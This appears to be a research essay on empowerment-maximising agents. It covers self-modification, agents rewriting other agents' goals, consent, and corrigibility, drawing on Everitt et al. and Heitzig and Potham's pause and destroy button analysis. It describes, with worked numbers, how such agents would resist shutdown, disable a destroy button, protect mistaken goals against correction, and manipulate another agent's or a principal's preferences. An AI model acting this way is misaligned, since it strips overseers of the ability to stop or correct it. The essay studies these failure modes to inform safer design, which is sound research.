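There appears to be no published experiment in which empowerment-maximising agents can repair or maintain one another. The closest studies each lack an essential part of such an experiment.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) includes both repair and exact empowerment calculations in a small simulated ring world. With repair switched on, a measure of the system's failure to keep a stable identity fell from 1 to 0. But the agent doesn't choose repair to gain empowerment, and there is no second agent to repair.

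In *Inner Attention Supported Adaptive Cooperation for Heterogeneous Multi Robots Teaming* (2020), robots learn which teammates to pay attention to. When one breaks down, the others keep working with those that still function. A may likewise have a third choice besides the key and the repair, which is to work with another robot. If that robot can take B's place, a selfish A gains little by repairing B, even if B was useful before.

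A damaged robot may also recover without a repairer. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) describes robots that learn new ways to move after losing a leg or suffering a motor fault. They recovered most of their ability to get around, both in simulation and in tests with a real six-legged robot. The more B can recover by itself, the less A's repair adds to either robot's empowerment.

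Yoshida and Man's field already includes breakdowns and rescues that take time. Researchers could replace the reward with each agent's own empowerment, its partner's, or a weighted sum of the two, and add an alternative to rescuing, like the key in the first example. If that example is right, agents will switch from the key to the rescue when the weighted gain to the partner exceeds the weighted gain from the key. To test whether selfish agents repair each other, researchers would also need to vary how often agents break down, how far ahead they plan and whether a rescued agent later helps its rescuer.

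## When an agent has reason to modify itself or others, or to accept modification

An agent that can repair a partner's wheel can usually also fit a different kind, and one that can restore a partner's planning software can also change the goals it plans for. Repair is complete once the other agent has its old abilities back, but modification has no set endpoint, so the changes an agent makes depend entirely on its objective.

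### Choosing a body

In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues drew on several scenarios with abstract organisms to propose that empowerment could identify the direction in which an organism's sensors and actuators tend to evolve or adapt. Capdepuy also treats the evolution of sensors and actuators as a way to maximise empowerment, and explains what empowerment could add to natural selection. Selection works over generations and explains why adaptable animals do well, but not what guides an animal that has lost a leg towards a new way of walking. An agent can calculate its empowerment within its own lifetime, so empowerment could guide such changes.

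The five-by-five grid shows how this would work. Suppose an agent at the centre can at first only step left or right or stay, and perceives only its column. With a horizon of 2, its empowerment in bits under different changes to its body is:

| Moves | Perceives column | Perceives column and row |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right, stay | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| The same, plus up and down | 2.32 | 3.70 |
| The same, plus all four diagonals | 2.32 | 4.64 |

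Neither the new moves nor a row sensor raises empowerment alone, because the agent has to be able to both change its row and perceive it. Together they add 1.38 bits. A process that keeps only changes that raise empowerment immediately would never find this pair. To find it, the process would also have to keep some changes that make no difference at first.

An extra sensor, or an extra action that the agent is free to ignore, can never lower potential empowerment. If additions carry no penalty, a maximiser has no reason to refuse them, and it may choose useless ones. Suppose the agent with five moves adds a sensor that records its own motor commands. It can then distinguish all 25 two-step sequences and has 4.64 bits, as much as the diagonal moves would give it, although it can't reach a single new cell. With a horizon of 10, the same sensor gives it 23.2 bits. Anyone who lets an agent choose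 its own sensors therefore has to penalise additions or limit the choice.

### Rewriting policies and goals

An agent that can edit its own program can change its goals and how it makes decisions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this by giving every action two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. In this model, the agent can choose almost any modification at any time.

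What it chooses depends on how it evaluates the future. Let $h$ be the history so far and $h'$ the history one step later. Everitt and colleagues call an agent realistic if it values a world action $\check a$ combined with a new policy $\pi'$ at

$$Q(h,(\check a,\pi'))=\mathbb{E}\big[u(h')+\gamma V^{\pi'}(h')\big],$$

where $u$ is its current utility function and $V^{\pi'}$ is the value, also by current standards, of letting the new policy take over. An ignorant agent uses its current policy in place of $\pi'$, as if the modification would have no effect on its behaviour. A hedonistic agent replaces $u$ with whatever utility function it will have by then.

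In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step by playing well and would earn 0.1 by the original standard if it stopped caring about chess. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three agents would value the future as follows:

| Agent | Keeps its goal | Rewrites its goal | What it does |
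|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only modify itself into agents that also act optimally by the original goal. Hibbard had already shown that at least one optimal policy involves no self-modification. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

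The proof assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and knows what each modification would do. It also assumes that the agent's utility and beliefs don't depend on the modifications. Potential empowerment satisfies the condition on utility if the agent's body stays the same, because it depends only on the state of the world. A realistic agent with this objective would therefore keep the objective. Effective empowerment depends on the agent's policy, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

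Changes to the body also raise the question of whether an agent should count future outcomes with the sensors it has now or with those it will have then. If it uses its present sensors, it gains no empowerment from recording its own commands, but an agent that perceives only its column also gains none from adding the row sensor and the moves that go with it. If it uses its future sensors, it values both the useful upgrade and the useless record, and empowerment alone can't distinguish them.

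### How small errors grow

No real agent chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens to the guarantee when an agent is only nearly optimal. If its first choice loses at most $\epsilon$ of discounted value, the expected loss in future value at step $t$ can be as large as

$$\min\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

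The second term is all the value there is to lose. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound grows like this:

| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 45 | 10 |

The growth comes from discounting. Suppose the agent replaces itself with a successor that works perfectly for 44 steps and then never does anything useful again. Measured from the first step, the discounted loss is only 0.097, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.1 might accept the replacement. Without self-modification, an agent that is nearly optimal in every situation stays nearly optimal.

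Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous in this model. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to $\epsilon$ at each step, it loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, a limit that doesn't grow with time because the agent keeps choosing successors that are optimal under its nearly correct utility function. Tětek and colleagues prove similar limits for slightly wrong beliefs about the world and for excessive impatience.

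An agent that works from an empowerment estimate can have both kinds of fault. A small error in the estimate acts like a slightly wrong utility function, while the error from failing to find the best action can grow. These results are worst cases, so they don't predict that a typical agent will decay. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent. If someone could restore a good policy every 10 steps, the bound in the table would reset each time and never exceed 0.26.

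### Changing what another agent wants or does

In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent modifies only itself. No published experiment appears to test whether an empowerment maximiser would rewrite another agent, but the definitions imply what it would gain. In three constructed cases, agent A can edit the policy of agent B:

| What A maximises | Change A makes to B | Bits before | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|
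| B's potential empowerment | Replaces B's goals | 1 | 1 |
| B's effective empowerment | Makes B choose evenly between two options | 0.47 | 1 |
| A's own empowerment | Makes B obey A's signal | 0 | 1 |

In the first case, B can bring about either of two outcomes whatever its goals are, so A loses nothing by replacing those goals. Over a longer time, A may gain by replacing them. If B wants to live in a corner of the grid, it has 2.58 bits of empowerment there. An A that adds up B's potential empowerment over time gains 1.12 bits per step by making B prefer the centre. A could also help by making the corner less confined, but the objective doesn't favour that over changing B's preference.

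In the second case, B drinks tea nine days in ten and coffee on the other, and always gets what it chooses. Its effective empowerment is the entropy of that choice, 0.47 bits. If A makes B indifferent between the two, B chooses each equally often and its effective empowerment rises to 1 bit. Effective empowerment therefore doesn't protect B's goals either. It penalises changes that make B's behaviour less varied, but it rewards A for weakening a strong preference.

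In the third case, B controls a two-way switch and sets it at random. A can send B a signal but can't reach the switch. Once A has made B follow the signal, A decides the switch's position and gains 1 bit of empowerment. Giving weight to B's potential empowerment wouldn't prevent this, because B could still set the switch either way if it acted differently. The transfer empowerment from A's signal to B's next action also rises from 0 to 1 bit, so including it in the objective gives A more reason to take control of B. B's effective empowerment, measured after B has seen the signal, falls from 1 bit to 0. A would leave B alone if it gave B's effective empowerment more weight than its own empowerment and the transfer term combined.

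Individual power, the count of goals a person could attain, has a similar gap. Heitzig and Potham's robot doesn't represent which goal a person has, so replacing that goal doesn't affect its score. Heitzig and Potham also note that if people's accuracy in choosing varies between situations, the robot has an incentive to bring about situations in which they choose better. For someone with two options, raising the accuracy parameter $\beta$ from 2 to 3 adds 0.23 bits. Either a good night's sleep or a drug that the robot gives without asking could raise $\beta$ that much.

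### Consent

Suppose A gives B the ability to take the four diagonal steps. At the centre of the grid, this raises B's empowerment from 3.70 to 4.64 bits. The increase is the same whether B asked for the upgrade, accepted it reluctantly or received it without knowing, because empowerment depends only on what B can do afterwards.

Designers can make an empowerment objective account for part of consent by counting B's answer as one of B's options. In this version, the outcome includes which body B has, and the horizon covers B's answer and the two moves after it. If A imposes the upgrade, B can reach 25 outcomes, or 4.64 bits. If A asks and respects the answer, B can reach 25 outcomes with the new body and 13 with the old one, for a total of 38 outcomes, or 5.25 bits. A therefore gains about 0.6 bits by asking.

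But once B has refused, it has only 3.70 bits, and A would gain 0.94 by overruling it. If A is going to do that, B never really had the option to refuse, and the extra 0.61 bits don't exist. A therefore has to commit in advance to accepting B's refusal. Heitzig and Potham prove that their robot would make such commitments, because a person who knows how the robot will react can plan better. Their proof covers an idealised case with one perfectly rational person and a robot that can commit itself to any fixed course of action.

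Commitment still leaves two problems. A could first change B so that B says yes. This would leave B's potential empowerment at 5.25 bits, because B could in principle still say no. Asking may also lose more bits than it adds if the upgrade is large and available only now. People usually treat a refusal as final, but when consent is treated as an option, other options can outweigh it.

A stricter rule could borrow the realistic agent's test. A would change B only if B would prefer the change, judging by its present goals and knowing how it would behave afterwards. This would rule out making the tea drinker indifferent or the switch operator obedient, unless they wanted to become so. A would have to know B's goals or ask, and it would need another rule for when B is too badly damaged to answer.

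### Whether an agent accepts correction

The realistic agent protects its goal even if its designers made a mistake in writing it. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback because the agent will resist if the designers try to correct its utility function. If the designers want the agent to learn its values gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning.

Guckelsberger and Salge concluded that an agent that maximises its own empowerment would resist being switched off. An agent that maximises people's power instead has a reason to allow this, because that power includes being able to command, stop or reprogram a machine.

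Heitzig and Potham argue that a robot with this objective would be corrigible, meaning that it would let people correct it. One of their cases concerns mistaken orders. A person wants the robot to do either A or B, but errs 10% of the time at each step. The robot commits to acting only after an order and $k-1$ confirmations, and starts again if any confirmation fails. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate and $\gamma_h$ the person's discount factor, the person's capability for either goal is

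$$C=\frac{\gamma_h^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\big)}.$$

With $\gamma_h=0.99$, this is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment does not account for mistakes.

### The pause button and the destroy button

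A second case deals with switching the robot off. A person has $y$ bits of power while the robot is active and only $x$ bits while it is paused or after it has been destroyed. The robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. The person might want to be able to choose whether the robot runs, so each working button adds 1 bit to their power until the robot is destroyed. The robot expects the person to keep it paused with probability $p$ at each step and to destroy it with probability $q$.

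Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will usually disable the destroy button, because destruction ends its help for good. It will leave the pause button working unless it expects people to use the buttons too often or thinks its help is too valuable to interrupt. In their numerical example, the person has 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without, and the robot's discount factor is 0.99. With these values, the robot tolerates a pause probability of up to about 1 in 11.

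That figure appears to be too high. Their proof scores a state in which the person has $y$ bits as $-1/y$, for parameters $\xi=\eta=1$, but their definition of long-term power gives $-2^{-y}$. With the definition, the robot prefers an enabled pause button to none only if

$$\gamma_r\,p\,(2^{\,y-x}-1)<1.$$

In the same example, the limit is then about 1 in 1,000. The same correction gives these limits for other amounts of help, where the last column assumes that the robot expects no pauses:

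| What the robot's help adds | Highest chance of a pause it tolerates per step | Highest chance of destruction it tolerates per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | Any | 1 in 600 |
| 2 bits | 1 in 3 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 5 bits | 1 in 31 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400,000 |

Heitzig and Potham's qualitative conclusion still holds, but the robot's tolerance falls much faster as it becomes more useful. With 10 bits of help, people can attain about a thousand times as many goals. They would hope for that from a very capable machine, but such a machine would also be the least likely to let them stop it.

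The same reasoning should apply to reprogramming, because a change that people can reverse resembles pausing the robot, while a permanent change resembles destroying it. The robot would therefore accept a trial of new goals more readily than a permanent replacement, unless it expected the new goals to give people more power.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) had reached the same conclusions about the buttons informally in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. To make the robot more corrigible, they also had it assume that people's goals can change at any moment. Under that assumption, an irreversible action that carries out a person's current order may prevent them from achieving a later goal.

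In the 2025 paper's experiment, a locked door in a small grid world stands between a person and a goal the robot doesn't know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This supports the claim that the objective can produce help. The grid had no pause button, so the experiment provides no evidence about correction.

### A robot that may be flawed

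In the button model, the robot always adds to people's power while it is active, so every pause is a loss apart from the value of being able to choose. The model leaves out the main reason people want to stop a machine, which is that something is wrong with it. A robot that wrongly believed it was helping would disable the button by the same calculation.

A little self-doubt changes the result. Suppose the robot believes that it adds 10 bits, but allows for a chance $c$ that it is flawed and takes 5 bits away from people. People always pause a flawed robot, and pause a sound one by mistake 5% of the time. If $c$ is zero, the robot disables the button. Counting only the current step, it leaves the button on as soon as $c$ exceeds about 1 in 1,300, because people lose so much when they can't stop a harmful robot.

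In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham similarly suggest that the robot would assume a small rate at which it becomes corrupted and starts to minimise people's power. They don't apply this to the two buttons. The remedy works only if the robot can't reason away its doubt, so the designer would have to fix the chance of a flaw and not let the robot estimate it. The robot also needs to expect that people will notice the flaw. If it thinks they can't tell good behaviour from bad, it will again see the button as a source of mistakes.

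### Correction as the only aim

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) argue that an agent's only aim should be to empower its principal (the person it answers to) to correct the agent's flaws. Heitzig and Potham instead want corrigibility to follow from a broader concern for everyone's power.

The single aim has a clear advantage in the button case. If we measure it as the capacity of the channel from the principal's instructions to the agent's later behaviour, a working pause button contributes 1 bit and a disabled one contributes none. This measure doesn't depend on how much the agent helps, so a very useful agent has no more reason to disable the button than a useless one. A realistic agent with this aim would also avoid modifying itself in ways that made it harder to correct, so its drive to preserve its goal would protect the principal's control.

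But if the aim of keeping an agent correctable is measured in bits, it inherits several faults of empowerment. Swapping the effects of two commands leaves the number of bits unchanged, so the measure must also check that a correction does what the principal intended. The measure also penalizes permanent shutdown, because nobody can correct an agent that no longer exists. If the agent adds up the principal's control over future steps, at 1 bit per step with a discount factor of 0.9, staying available scores 10 bits and shutdown scores zero. The agent would therefore resist shutdown, the correction that matters most when all others have failed. Counting only the principal's current control would avoid this, but would give the agent no reason to preserve that control for later.

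An empowerment objective also doesn't stop an agent from changing its principal's mind. If the agent persuades the principal never to press the button, the full bit of capacity remains, because the principal could still press it. The agent would need the consent rule, or something like it, to leave the principal's judgement alone.

Finally, the aim concerns only one person. An agent that is perfectly correctable by its principal will help that principal take options away from others, unless the principal decides against it. Heitzig and Potham's objective counts everyone's power, which gives the agent a reason to refuse. For the same reason, their robot may keep running when its user wants it to stop, if it calculates that other people would lose too much. An agent can't always yield to one person and also always protect everyone else, so a designer has to decide which takes priority.
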